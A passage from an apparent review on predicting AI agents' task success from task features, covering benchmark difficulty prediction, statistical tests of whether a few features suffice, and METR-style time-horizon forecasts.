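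A rank correlation of 0.4 still leaves many pairs of tasks in the wrong order. In a separate comparison of regression methods, ridge regression on all features correctly ordered 68% of pairs of new tasks and 60% of pairs on unseen benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rank correlations there, 0.454 and 0.277, were somewhat higher than those in the table, so neither set of figures is exact. Results on unseen benchmarks varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between benchmarks, so the predicted order was probably worthless on some of them.

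More flexible methods did not help with unseen benchmarks. A random forest was the best method for new tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.475, but the worst for unseen benchmarks, at 0.130. Adding more small models improved predictions for familiar benchmarks but not consistently for unseen ones. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the extra entropy measurements reflect phrasing and formatting typical of particular benchmarks.

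The time a skilled person needs may be a better guide than any of these features. Krsteski and Meyer used fitted difficulty to predict human time on 1,676 tasks with recorded times, and the rank correlation was 0.42 on held-out tasks and averaged 0.46 on held-out benchmarks. Those tasks are a selected third of the data, so these results are only loosely comparable with the table. A forecaster would also have to obtain the human times first.

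Embeddings did badly here but nearly matched rubric grades in Ge and colleagues' tests on new tasks. Ge and colleagues' embeddings came from a large language model that had read the reference solution, whereas Krsteski and Meyer applied a small embedding model to reasoning that Claude wrote without seeing one. The choice of text may also matter. In the larger Messier corpus, Krsteski and colleagues applied the same small embedding model directly to the tasks' instructions and reached a rank correlation of 0.263 within benchmarks, more than twice the 0.107 in the table. However, the two studies also differ in their tasks and in how they processed the embeddings.

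The Messier corpus, which covers 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks, allows a direct comparison of task descriptions and benchmark averages as predictors. For 9,299 of the tasks, Krsteski and colleagues predicted both raw difficulty and difficulty standardised within each benchmark. They scored both sets of predictions by Spearman's rank correlation, using five-fold cross-validation.

| Predictor | Raw difficulty | Difficulty within the benchmark |
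|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average difficulty | 0.465 | −0.081 |
| Embedding of the instruction | 0.484 | 0.263 |
| Embedding of all descriptions and the correct answer | 0.508 | 0.298 |

For raw difficulty, the instruction adds only 0.019 to what the benchmark's average already provides, so reading the tasks helps little in telling which are hard overall once their benchmark is known. Within a benchmark, the average is useless, but the descriptions do help. The average's negative score is probably a side effect of the test. When the held-out tasks happen to be harder than usual, the remaining training tasks are easier than usual, so their average errs in the wrong direction. Zero is therefore a fairer baseline than that negative score.

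These figures cover only tasks on which agents' results differed, because the researchers dropped the others before fitting difficulties. That removed almost all of HarveyAI-Lab, a benchmark of 1,000 legal tasks. Each task has between 23 and 194 checks, and an agent must pass all of them to complete it. Only 0.17% of runs succeeded, although the average run passed 29% of the checks. Fitted difficulties can't be used to distinguish tasks on which agents pass nearly every check from tasks on which they pass none.

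### One agent, many repositories

All the results so far depend on abilities or difficulties fitted to many agents. Al-Haque and Johnson instead predicted the results of a single agent, the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the scaffold OpenHands. They trained XGBoost on 36,615 tasks and tested it on 9,154 others. Its inputs were 54 measurements of each task's reference solution, repository and prompt. It predicted whether the agent would complete a task at least once in several attempts, with an AUC of 0.863. Its Brier score was 0.129, against 0.219 for forecasting the overall success rate for every task. Differences in ability between agents can't inflate the AUC when there is only one agent, so this looks like the strongest result so far.

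XGBoost's predictions may depend heavily on recognising repositories. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, with an average of about 29 tasks each. The researchers split the data by task, so a typical repository had about 24 tasks in the training set and 6 in the test set. The 14 repository measurements, such as the number of files and the total size in bytes, are the same or nearly the same for all tasks from one repository, so together they can identify it. XGBoost could then learn that the agent usually succeeds in a particular repository, without learning anything about size that would hold in others.

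The results fit this explanation. Repository measurements alone gave an AUC of 0.839, even though they barely differ between tasks in the same repository. Logistic regression, which can't pick out individual repositories from such measurements, reached only 0.750 with all the features. But XGBoost would also do better if size had a real, nonlinear effect. Testing on repositories left out of training would distinguish the two explanations, and a repository's past success rate would be the natural baseline.

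Al-Haque and Johnson's only baseline predicts success on every task. They did not try predicting from the average success rate of each data source, although about four fifths of the tasks come from SWE-Smith and the rest from SWE-Rebench. Source averages could not explain the whole result, however. With an overall success rate of 67.5%, the AUC from source averages could be at most about 0.82, and only if the agent failed every SWE-Rebench task.

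Measurements of the reference solution alone gave an AUC of 0.846. The three most influential features were the number of lines the solution deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the distance between those places. Higher values of each made failure more likely. These features differ between tasks in the same repository, so they are less open to the objection about fingerprints.

A new bug has no reference solution yet, so only the repository and prompt measurements are available. Together they reached an AUC of 0.839, no better than the repository measurements alone. If all of a developer's tasks are in one repository, the repository measurements hardly vary, so predictions depend mostly on the prompt. The 27 prompt features, mostly counts of grammatical structures, had an AUC of 0.599.

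Al-Haque and Johnson argue that prompt features matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one prompt feature was among the five largest influences on the forecast for 70% of tasks with a near-average forecast, compared with 7% of the tasks that looked hardest. This is weak evidence, because a forecast stays near the average when the other features have little effect on it or cancel out. Prompt features will therefore often rank higher for such tasks even if their influence is small.

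### How much depends on having the solution?

Lee and colleagues measured 151 features of coding tasks and used them to predict the share of agents that would fail each task. They divided SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified comes, into three parts and added a fourth set of 300 newer tasks from SWE-bench-Live. They tested the predictions on each set after training on the other three. The rank correlation between predicted and actual failure rates was between 0.54 and 0.62 for the parts of SWE-bench and 0.476 for SWE-bench-Live.

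These correlations are roughly twice those Krsteski and Meyer report for unseen benchmarks, but the prediction task was easier. The three parts of SWE-bench come from the same 12 repositories, so only SWE-bench-Live resembles a new benchmark, and even it involves the same kind of work. Lee and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly.

Most of the predictive power came from features that can be computed only with access to the solution or the tests. Lee and colleagues sorted their features into groups and correlated each group's contribution to the forecasts with observed failure rates.

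| Feature group | Rank correlation with failure rate |
|---|---|
| Size and structure of the solution | 0.412 |
| Difference between the issue and the solution | 0.347 |
| Tests | 0.338 |
| Clues to where the fix belongs | 0.255 |
| Combinations of features from different groups | 0.199 |
| Wording and structure of the issue | 0.052 |
| Structure and history of the code around the fix | 0.030 |

Even the clues to where the fix belongs depend partly on the solution, because judging whether the issue points to the right files requires knowing which files the solution changes. The near-zero figure for the surrounding code contrasts with the 0.839 that Al-Haque and Johnson obtained from repositories alone. The two feature groups are not identical, but the contrast adds to the suspicion that their model recognised repositories.

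Simple measurements of the issue did badly in both studies. But in Ge and colleagues' tests, Claude's grades based on the issue alone raised the AUC on SWE-bench Verified from 0.718 to 0.786, 30% of the way to the ceiling. When a forecaster doesn't have the solution, a language model's judgement of what an issue demands currently seems to be a better source of features than counts of the issue's words and clauses.

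Lee and colleagues' predicted failure rates were also poorly calibrated in places. They adjusted the rates for each test set using the results of two older agents, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, where the rank correlation was highest, the predicted failure rates were off by an average of 25 percentage points. Among tasks with a predicted failure rate of 60% to 80%, the median observed rate was 48%. This is probably because many of the other agents were stronger than those two.

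A task's solution does not always show that the task is hard, either. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all 19 of their agents failed, although each solution changes at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that each task would take an engineer less than an hour. In one, a plotting library doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it on a high-resolution screen. The fix takes three lines, but writing it requires knowing that the library stores the original resolution separately. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten, but fixed none of the bugs.

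Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these tasks with 25 that had similarly small solutions and that every agent completed. Five of 90 features differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. Two of the five, both counts of the tests that a correct fix must make pass, differed more clearly and are less likely to be due to chance. The researchers attribute the failures to gaps in the agents' knowledge of how the software fits together. Some of the failures may instead be due to faulty tasks. An OpenAI audit cited by Krsteski and Meyer found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents often failed.

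## How can one test whether a few features are enough?

Al-Haque and Johnson used 54 features of each coding task, and Lee and colleagues used 151. Someone has to collect these for every new task, and some, such as those taken from the reference solution, may not exist when the forecast is needed. It is therefore useful to test whether a few features would predict as well as the full set.

### What "enough" means

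Call the short list S and the remaining features R. S is a sufficient subset if success is independent of R once S is known:

P(success | S, R) = P(success | S).

Suppose we take all the tasks with the same value of S and group them by R. If S is sufficient, every group has the same success rate.

The definition compares S only with other measured features, so a sufficient subset can still predict badly if none of the measured features is closely related to success. There can also be more than one sufficient subset. For example, if a table records the length of each solution in both lines and characters, a forecaster can probably drop either measurement but not both.

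Sufficiency is a statement about independence, but one can restate it as a statement about forecasts. The best forecast from a set of features X has a Brier score of p − E[r(X)²], where r(X) is the true success rate among tasks with those features. The cost of using S alone is the difference between two such scores:

E[r(S, R)²] − E[r(S)²] = E[(r(S, R) − r(S))²].

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it is zero only if r(S, R) and r(S) agree on essentially every task, which is the definition of sufficiency. S is therefore sufficient exactly when the best possible forecast from S scores as well as the best possible forecast from S and R together. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) proves the same equivalence for every strictly proper score, provided the model is flexible enough to represent the true success rates.

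This example shows why the score has to be strictly proper. An agent completes 90% of short tasks in any programming language, but its results on long tasks depend on the language.

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Success rate | Forecast from length | Forecast from length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long, familiar language | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Long, unfamiliar language | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

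Knowing the language improves the Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13, so length alone is not enough. But if we round each forecast to "success" or "failure" and count errors, both forecasts are wrong 20% of the time. On long tasks in a familiar language, guessing either success or failure is wrong half the time, so the better forecast doesn't lower the error rate.

An inflexible model can make features seem more or less informative than they are. If success depends on the square of a task's length, logistic regression will predict better when given the squared length as an extra feature, although the square contains no new information. Two features that matter only in combination won't improve a model that only adds up separate effects. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, logistic regression predicted much worse than XGBoost, so a subset test based on logistic regression would reveal little about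 the features themselves.

### A procedure

To test a short list, one can compare a reduced model, which uses only S, with a full model, which uses S and R:

1. Choose S from theory or from the training data alone.
2. State the largest loss one would tolerate, such as 0.005 on the Brier score. (Forecasts that are off by 10 percentage points on half of the tasks cost this much.)
3. Divide the tasks into folds, keeping related tasks, such as variations of one task or tasks from one repository, in the same fold.
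4. Fit both models on the same training folds, tuning each one separately.
5. For each held-out result, subtract the full model's squared error from the reduced model's.
6. Average these differences and calculate a 95% confidence interval by resampling whole tasks.
7. Accept S if the entire interval lies below the tolerated loss, and reject it if the entire interval lies above. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

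Ge and colleagues chose their standard 15 rubric features by hand, looking for ones that were useful on all four coding benchmarks. To limit overfitting, they made this choice using a different random division of the tasks from the one in the main test. But both divisions contain the same tasks, so the choice could still reflect chance patterns in the tasks later used for testing.

Comparing the models result by result, as in the fifth step, removes much of the noise. An unlucky failure on an easy task raises both models' errors by about the same amount, so subtracting one error from the other mostly cancels the increase.

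Resampling means drawing tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and recalculating the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Each draw should include every agent's result on the task, because results on the same task are not independent.

The width of an interval can depend heavily on what one resamples. On new GSO tasks, the rubric grades raised Ge and colleagues' AUC by 0.061 over the agent's average, with an interval from 0.054 to 0.067 that came from resampling 20 random ways of dividing the same tasks into folds. When they treated GSO as an unseen benchmark, they resampled its tasks, and the gain of 0.105 had an interval from 0.040 to 0.166, about ten times as wide. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the narrow interval mainly shows how little the result depends on the division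 into folds. It doesn't show how much the result would change with another set of GSO-like tasks.

With limited data, the reduced model can predict better than the full model because of estimation error or chance. When Ge and colleagues added the reference solution to the text they embedded, the AUC on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 0.776 to 0.767. The procedure therefore tests whether S is enough for models trained on this much data. That is usually what a forecaster needs to know, but a subset that passes with 100 training tasks may fail with 10,000, once the full model has enough data to make use of the other features.

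### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In the Animal-AI comparison, the decision tree with three relevant features had an error rate of 20.6%, compared with 19.7% for the tree with all the features. The difference of 0.9 percentage points is an imprecise estimate, although it looks small enough to ignore.

The 68 agents and 99 tasks give 6,732 results, so a quarter of them, 1,683, were held out. The two trees' error counts differ only where one tree was right and the other wrong. Burnell and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so assume it was 10% of the time. Each held-out result then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gap, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.009², or about 0.10. The standard error is

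√(0.10 / 1,683) = 0.0077,

or about 0.8 points. The 95% interval is 0.9 ± 1.5, which runs from −0.6 to 2.4 points.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of 2.4 points. The squared error of the agents' averages suggests that rounding them would have given an error rate of about 25%. If so, the full tree's advantage was about 5 points, and the missing features could account for nearly half of it.

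Even this interval is too narrow, because each task supplied about 17 of the held-out results. If the trees' predictions differ on a task for one agent, they will probably differ on it for others. A correlation of only 0.1 between differences on the same task would multiply the variance by 1 + 16 × 0.1 = 2.6 and widen the interval to between −1.5 and 3.3 points.

A small test makes it easy to find "no significant difference". With 100 held-out results, the interval would extend about 6 points either way, and almost any subset of features would pass. The procedure therefore requires the whole interval to lie below a loss chosen in advance. If the tolerated loss were 1 point, the Animal-AI test could not have established that three features are enough, even if both trees had made the same number of errors. Establishing this would have taken more than 3,800 independent results.

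### Replacing features instead of removing them

Refitting a model for every candidate subset can take a lot of computation. A common shortcut, permutation importance, keeps the fitted model and shuffles one feature's values among the held-out tasks. The more the forecasts worsen, the more important the feature appears.

The shortcut misleads when features are correlated. In the Animal-AI tasks, for example, the reward's distance was correlated with whether it was behind the agent. Suppose success depends only on distance, but distant rewards are more often behind the agent. A tree trained on limited data may split on position as a stand-in for distance. Shuffling position then worsens the forecasts, so position looks important although distance alone is sufficient. Shuffling also creates combinations of distance and position that are rare in the real tasks, where the tree's forecasts are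 unreliable. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, explain that measures of this kind favour correlated features because they don't isolate what a feature adds to the others.

One can fix this by drawing each replacement value from the values that are plausible given the task's other features. In the example, this means shuffling position only among tasks with similar distances. The correlation between the features survives, and only the link between position and success at a given distance is broken. Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, turn the idea into a test for a single feature:

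1. Fit the model once and calculate its average error on held-out tasks.
2. Replace the feature's values with random draws that depend only on the other features.
3. Calculate the error again, without refitting the model.
4. Repeat the second and third steps K times.
5. Calculate the p-value, (1 + m)/(K + 1), where m is the number of replaced versions with an error no higher than the original.

For example, if 2 of 99 replaced versions do as well as the original data, the p-value is 3/100 = 0.03, which is evidence that the feature adds information beyond the other features.

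Watson and Wright's measure, the conditional predictive impact, is similar but can test several features at once. It replaces them with "knockoffs", artificial copies that have the same correlations as the originals but add no information about success. For every held-out result, one subtracts the error with the real features from the error with the knockoffs. The impact is the mean of these differences, and a paired t-test gives its p-value.

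A test of whether a few features are enough has to consider the features in R together. If R contains a solution's length in lines and in characters, neither measurement adds anything once the other is known, so each would fail when tested individually, even though a forecaster might still need one of them.

All of these tests can miss a useful feature. If the fitted model doesn't use a feature, replacing that feature's values changes nothing, even if the feature is informative. Tansey and colleagues warn that a poor model may leave the test with no power, although it won't produce extra false alarms. False alarms can occur if the method for drawing replacement values misestimates how the features are related.

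Replacing a feature's values with random ones raises a model's error more than removing the feature does. In the example of length and language, removing the language raises the Brier score by 0.02. If we instead assign each long task a random language, the model forecasts 0.1 for half of the familiar tasks and 0.5 for half of the unfamiliar ones, and its score rises by 0.04. For a perfect model and squared error, the increase from replacement is always exactly twice the increase from removal. A forecaster who has set a limit on how much the error may rise when features are removed should therefore refit the model without them or allow for this difference.

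Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A Simple Measure of Conditional Dependence*, avoid fitting a model altogether. For outcomes of 0 and 1, their measure is

T = 1 − (best Brier score using S and R) / (best Brier score using S).

T is 0 exactly when S is sufficient and 1 when adding R makes success perfectly predictable. It is the Brier skill score of the full forecast, with the reduced forecast as the baseline. In the example, T = 1 − 0.13/0.15 = 0.13.

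To estimate T, they find two neighbours for each task, the one most similar on S and the one most similar on S and R together. When outcomes are 0 or 1, the formula only requires counting over the tasks that the agent completed. Suppose the agent completed 100 tasks, and that it failed the nearest neighbour on S for 30 of them and the nearest neighbour on S and R together for 24. The estimate is then (30 − 24)/30 = 0.2. They also use T to choose a subset of features, adding the feature with the highest estimate at each step and stopping when no estimate is above zero. This can stop too early if features matter only in combination, so they suggest trying two or more at a time.

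The method suits short lists of features. With k continuous features, the theoretical bound on the estimation error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/k), where n is the number of tasks. Halving the bound takes about four times as many tasks with two features and about a thousand times as many with ten.

Azadkia and Chatterjee cite a proof that, for continuous features, no test can both limit false alarms whenever the features are enough and reliably detect when they aren't. Since no two tasks match exactly on a continuous feature, one has to assume something about how smoothly success rates change between similar tasks.

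### Removing ratings from the question-answering assessors

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports the most extensive subset tests for language models. The full assessor uses 18 rubric ratings and unguessability. Zhou and colleagues refitted it with four smaller sets of features. For one, they merged related scales into 11 broad ones, taking the highest rating in each group. For another, they kept only the six features with the highest permutation importance, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the formal sciences and unguessability. The table gives the AUC, with the calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 language models as before.

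| Features | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| 11 broad scales | 0.825 (0.011) | 0.797 (0.026) | 0.745 (0.042) |
| Six most important | 0.811 (0.012) | 0.784 (0.031) | 0.742 (0.056) |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 (0.010) | 0.798 (0.022) | 0.731 (0.042) |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 (0.006) | 0.701 (0.045) | 0.644 (0.089) |

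Using six features instead of all 19 lowers AUC by 0.028 on familiar tasks, about 8% of the full assessor's advantage over guessing. On unseen benchmarks, AUC falls by only 0.005, but calibration error rises from 3.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Six ratings could therefore be enough to rank questions by difficulty, but someone who needs accurate probabilities on a new benchmark has more reason to keep all 19.

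The six features have a slight unfair advantage on unseen benchmarks, because Zhou and colleagues chose them using assessors trained on all 20 benchmarks, including those they later held out. Permutation importance may also have missed a better set of six, because the ratings are correlated, but refitting the assessor still tests the chosen set directly. Zhou and colleagues report the AUCs without standard errors, so we can't tell whether a difference as small as 0.005 is real.

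The last two rows show that features can be useful on their own without being needed. Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reach an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks, but removing them from the full set lowers the AUC by only 0.012, because the other ratings already contain most of the same information. On unseen benchmarks the three reach only 0.644, which fits the suspicion that on familiar tasks they work partly by helping to identify the benchmark.

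### Removing sources of information from coding tasks

Ge and colleagues took unusual care to keep information from leaking between sources. Claude's grades for the issue can depend on having seen the solution, so deleting only the grade for the solution's complexity would leave some information about the solution in the other grades. For the subset tests, they removed each omitted source from Claude's instructions, had Claude grade the tasks again, and kept the 15 features with the largest weights from the remaining sources.

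| Sources used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Without the repository | 0.840 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.797 |
| Without the tests | 0.837 | 0.735 | 0.766 | 0.798 |
| Without the solution | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Issue only | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |

Every source is needed on at least one benchmark. The repository and the tests matter most on SWE-bench Pro, and the solution matters most on GSO, where removing it lowers the score by 0.046. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, removing any one source lowers the score by at most 0.002, and the issue alone scores within 0.010 of the full set.

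The sources also overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the repository, the tests and the solution one at a time worsens prediction by 0.005, 0.008 and 0.012, a total of 0.025. Removing all three together worsens it by 0.059. Someone who tested only single removals would conclude that each source hardly matters and might drop them all.

For the same reason, a source's apparent value depends on what the forecaster already has. When Ge and colleagues added sources one by one on SWE-bench Verified, starting from the issue and the repository, the tests raised the AUC from 0.797 to 0.833. The tests add only 0.008 when they come last, after the solution. A benchmark designer who has written tests but no solution therefore gains much more from the tests than the single removals suggest.

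Al-Haque and Johnson refitted XGBoost on every combination of their three feature groups.

| Feature groups | Number of features | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 0.129 |
| Solution and prompt | 40 | 0.850 | 0.135 |
| Repository and prompt | 41 | 0.839 | 0.138 |
| All three | 54 | 0.863 | 0.129 |

The 27 prompt features add almost nothing to the solution and repository measurements, which come close to a sufficient subset for this agent and familiar repositories. In new repositories, which the model could not recognise, the repository measurements might be less useful and the prompt features more useful.

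The average can also look unchanged even if the prompt matters for a small group of tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson think it matters most for tasks with a near-average forecast, which make up about 6% of the test set. If prompt features improved each of those forecasts by 10 percentage points, the overall Brier score would fall by only 0.06 × 0.1² = 0.0006, which could disappear in rounding. Comparing the two models' Brier scores on those tasks alone would test the argument.

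Al-Haque and Johnson also rank single features by Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over the possible orders of adding the features. Zheng and Raskutti show why such a ranking can't identify a sufficient subset. In their example, one feature influences a second, which influences a third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. The third is sufficient, but the Shapley values of the three are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so the two redundant features also appear to matter. Zheng and Raskutti propose using a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average one, which correctly gives the first two a value of zero. However, this would also discard both copies of a duplicated feature, and it can discard features that matter only in combination.

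### Why a sufficient subset may fail elsewhere

A feature can be unnecessary on one benchmark because it hardly varies there. This may be why information about the repository improves predictions less on SWE-bench Verified than on SWE-bench Pro, which has more varied repositories.

Features that usually occur together can also occur separately, as in the earlier example of long tasks that turned out to be repetitive. Length may be enough to predict performance on one benchmark only because every long task there is in an unfamiliar language. No test on that benchmark can show that length will stop being enough once some long tasks are in a familiar language.

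The features needed also depend on the agent. If one self-driving car fails on bends and another fails in fog, a list that serves both cars needs both features, though either car alone needs only one. The six ADeLe ratings show a milder difference between agents. On unseen benchmarks, they ranked questions better than the full set for o1, with an AUC of 0.737 against 0.710, but worse for Llama-3.1-405B, at 0.797 against 0.818. Even for o1, using only the six ratings raised the calibration error from 1.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

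Tests that pool agents can miss such differences. If a feature makes a task easier for half the agents and harder for the other half, its effects on the task's single fitted difficulty can cancel out. The feature then looks redundant, even though it would improve the forecast for every agent.

When testing whether a short list of features will work on a new benchmark, the sample size is therefore the number of benchmarks, not the number of tasks. In Ge and colleagues' results, leaving out the solution lowered AUC by 0.012, 0.002, 0.046 and 0.002 on the four benchmarks, an average of 0.016. If we treat the four as a random sample of coding benchmarks, the 95% interval for the average loss runs from about −0.02 to 0.05. A loss of 0.05 would be about half the improvement that the features gave over the agents' averages, so four benchmarks are too few to establish that a forecaster can do without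 the solution.

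## Do task features help forecast models that do not exist yet?

The forecasts so far have relied on past results from the agent, or at least from its language model, but a model that does not exist yet has no past results. In the Rasch formula, P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), both ability and difficulty are then unknown. Task features can help estimate the difficulty of future tasks, but not the ability of future models. Forecasters have to estimate that ability from its trend over time or over training compute.

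### Why a straight line through average scores fails

Suppose each new release of a model raises its ability by 1. Half of a benchmark's tasks are easy, with difficulty 0, and half are hard, with difficulty 3. Only releases 1 and 2 exist so far.

| Release | Ability | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Benchmark average | Straight line through releases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 5% | 27% | 27% |
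| 2 | 1 | 73% | 12% | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 27% | 57% | 58% |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% | 73% | 86% | 88% |
| 6 | 5 | 99% | 88% | 94% | 103% |

The line is almost perfect for releases 3 and 4, because gains on the hard tasks grow as gains on the easy ones shrink. After that its predictions are too high, and for release 6 it predicts a score above 100%. When scores are near zero, its predictions are too low. On a benchmark of only hard tasks, a line through 5% and 12% predicts 26% for release 4, which will score 50%.

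A forecaster can fix this without task features by fitting the line to the log-odds of the average score, ln(p / (1 − p)). The forecast for release 6 is then 92%, close to the true 94%. A feature model should therefore have to beat a trend in log-odds, not a straight line through percentages.

Features become useful when the task mix changes. If 90% of the tasks given to release 4 are hard, it will complete 55% of them (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5), while extrapolating the old average still gives about 73%. A forecaster can combine a forecast of ability with any set of tasks whose difficulties they can estimate.

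### Time horizons

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR in effect predicts an agent's performance from a single feature of the task, how long a skilled person takes to do it.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one-second choices to projects of many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each agent about eight times per task. For each agent they then fitted

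P(success) = σ(s × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and s are numbers that describe the agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is called the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula resembles the Rasch model, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR sets the difficulties in advance from how long the tasks take people, so it can fit the formula to one agent without results from any other. A forecaster can also apply the formula to a task that no agent has tried, if someone knows or can estimate how long the task takes a person.

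*Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) cites METR's estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. These estimates imply a slope of about 1, which means that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The model's chance of success on a two-hour task is therefore 33%.

The second step is to extend the trend in the horizon. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Two doublings after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon would be 236 minutes. If the slope is still 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 33% on eight-hour tasks, or an average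 of 56% on a set with equal numbers of both.

The trend has since become steeper. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth in METR's updated data at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. METR changed the tasks between the two estimates because most of the original ones took people 8 hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. But Kwa and colleagues had already found a doubling time of 143 days (4.7 months) for 2024 models on the original tasks, so the change of tasks is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration.

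For distant forecasts, the rate of growth matters far more than task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues give the example of extrapolating from o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, to a model that can do a month of work (167 hours). That takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If every task is twice as hard as its human time suggests, the model arrives only 0.6 years later. If each doubling takes twice as long, it arrives 4.8 years later. Better task features would correct an error in task difficulty but not one in the growth rate.

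### When the feature is measured badly

How long a task takes a human depends on who does it. On a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The three agents METR tested never completed it in about 30 runs.

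Errors in a feature can distort the trend too. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The doubling time was about 70 days, roughly half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The annotators had probably underestimated how long the easiest tasks take. METR's contractors needed an average of 33 minutes for four tasks that METR had counted as taking about 4 minutes. Early models could complete only easy tasks, so the low estimates shortened their horizons and made later progress look faster.

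Forecasters also need tasks near the horizon of the models they study. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours because too few tasks were hard enough. Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of specialist work. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours.

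### What human time leaves out

The average success rate across all models on a METR task closely tracks the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, with an R² of 0.83. Success rates still vary a lot among tasks of the same length. To find out why, Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 yes-or-no "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, whether a mistake is irreversible and whether some resource is limited. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

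Each extra point lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. The score explained 25% of the variance in these differences, so adding a second feature clearly helped prediction. But the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Using this relationship to predict success on such work means extrapolating well beyond the data.

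On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messy and tidy tasks. Over that period, messiness affected how hard tasks were but not how fast agents improved at them. A forecaster who adds a task feature to a single trend has to assume that the feature behaves this way.

Task features that predict how well current models perform may be less useful for later ones. Kwa and colleagues picked factors that they expected to trouble current models, and they warn that adjustments for messiness may work less well for models released long before or after their study. They also found that repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent, but only 2 of 32 by an agent using o1. Giving up too early rose from 8 runs to 16. A feature that measured how easily an agent could get stuck repeating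 failed actions would probably have predicted the GPT-4 agent's failures better than the o1 agent's.

A 2026 analysis looked for features that explain the results of newer models on METR's tasks. GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and graded the task on about 25 factors, such as how closely it resembled typical training tasks and whether an agent could easily check its own score. The analysis then compared these grades with how far four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, did better or worse than their fitted curves predicted. Only one factor, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was significant, and only barely, on one of three measures.

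Messiness may still matter despite this result. The later analysis tested each factor separately, and a sum of 16 weak factors can predict well even if none of them does alone. Its author also blames the result more on the limits of the method and data than on the hypotheses. But the analysis offers no evidence that a forecaster in 2026 could predict much better by adding such factors to human time.

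### A constant chance of failure

Ord proposes an even simpler formula for the effect of length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need, and that any failure ruins the task. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 0.5 chance of completing a one-day task has a 0.25 chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

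| Task length as a multiple of h | Constant failure rate | Logistic fit with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 92% | 89% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% |
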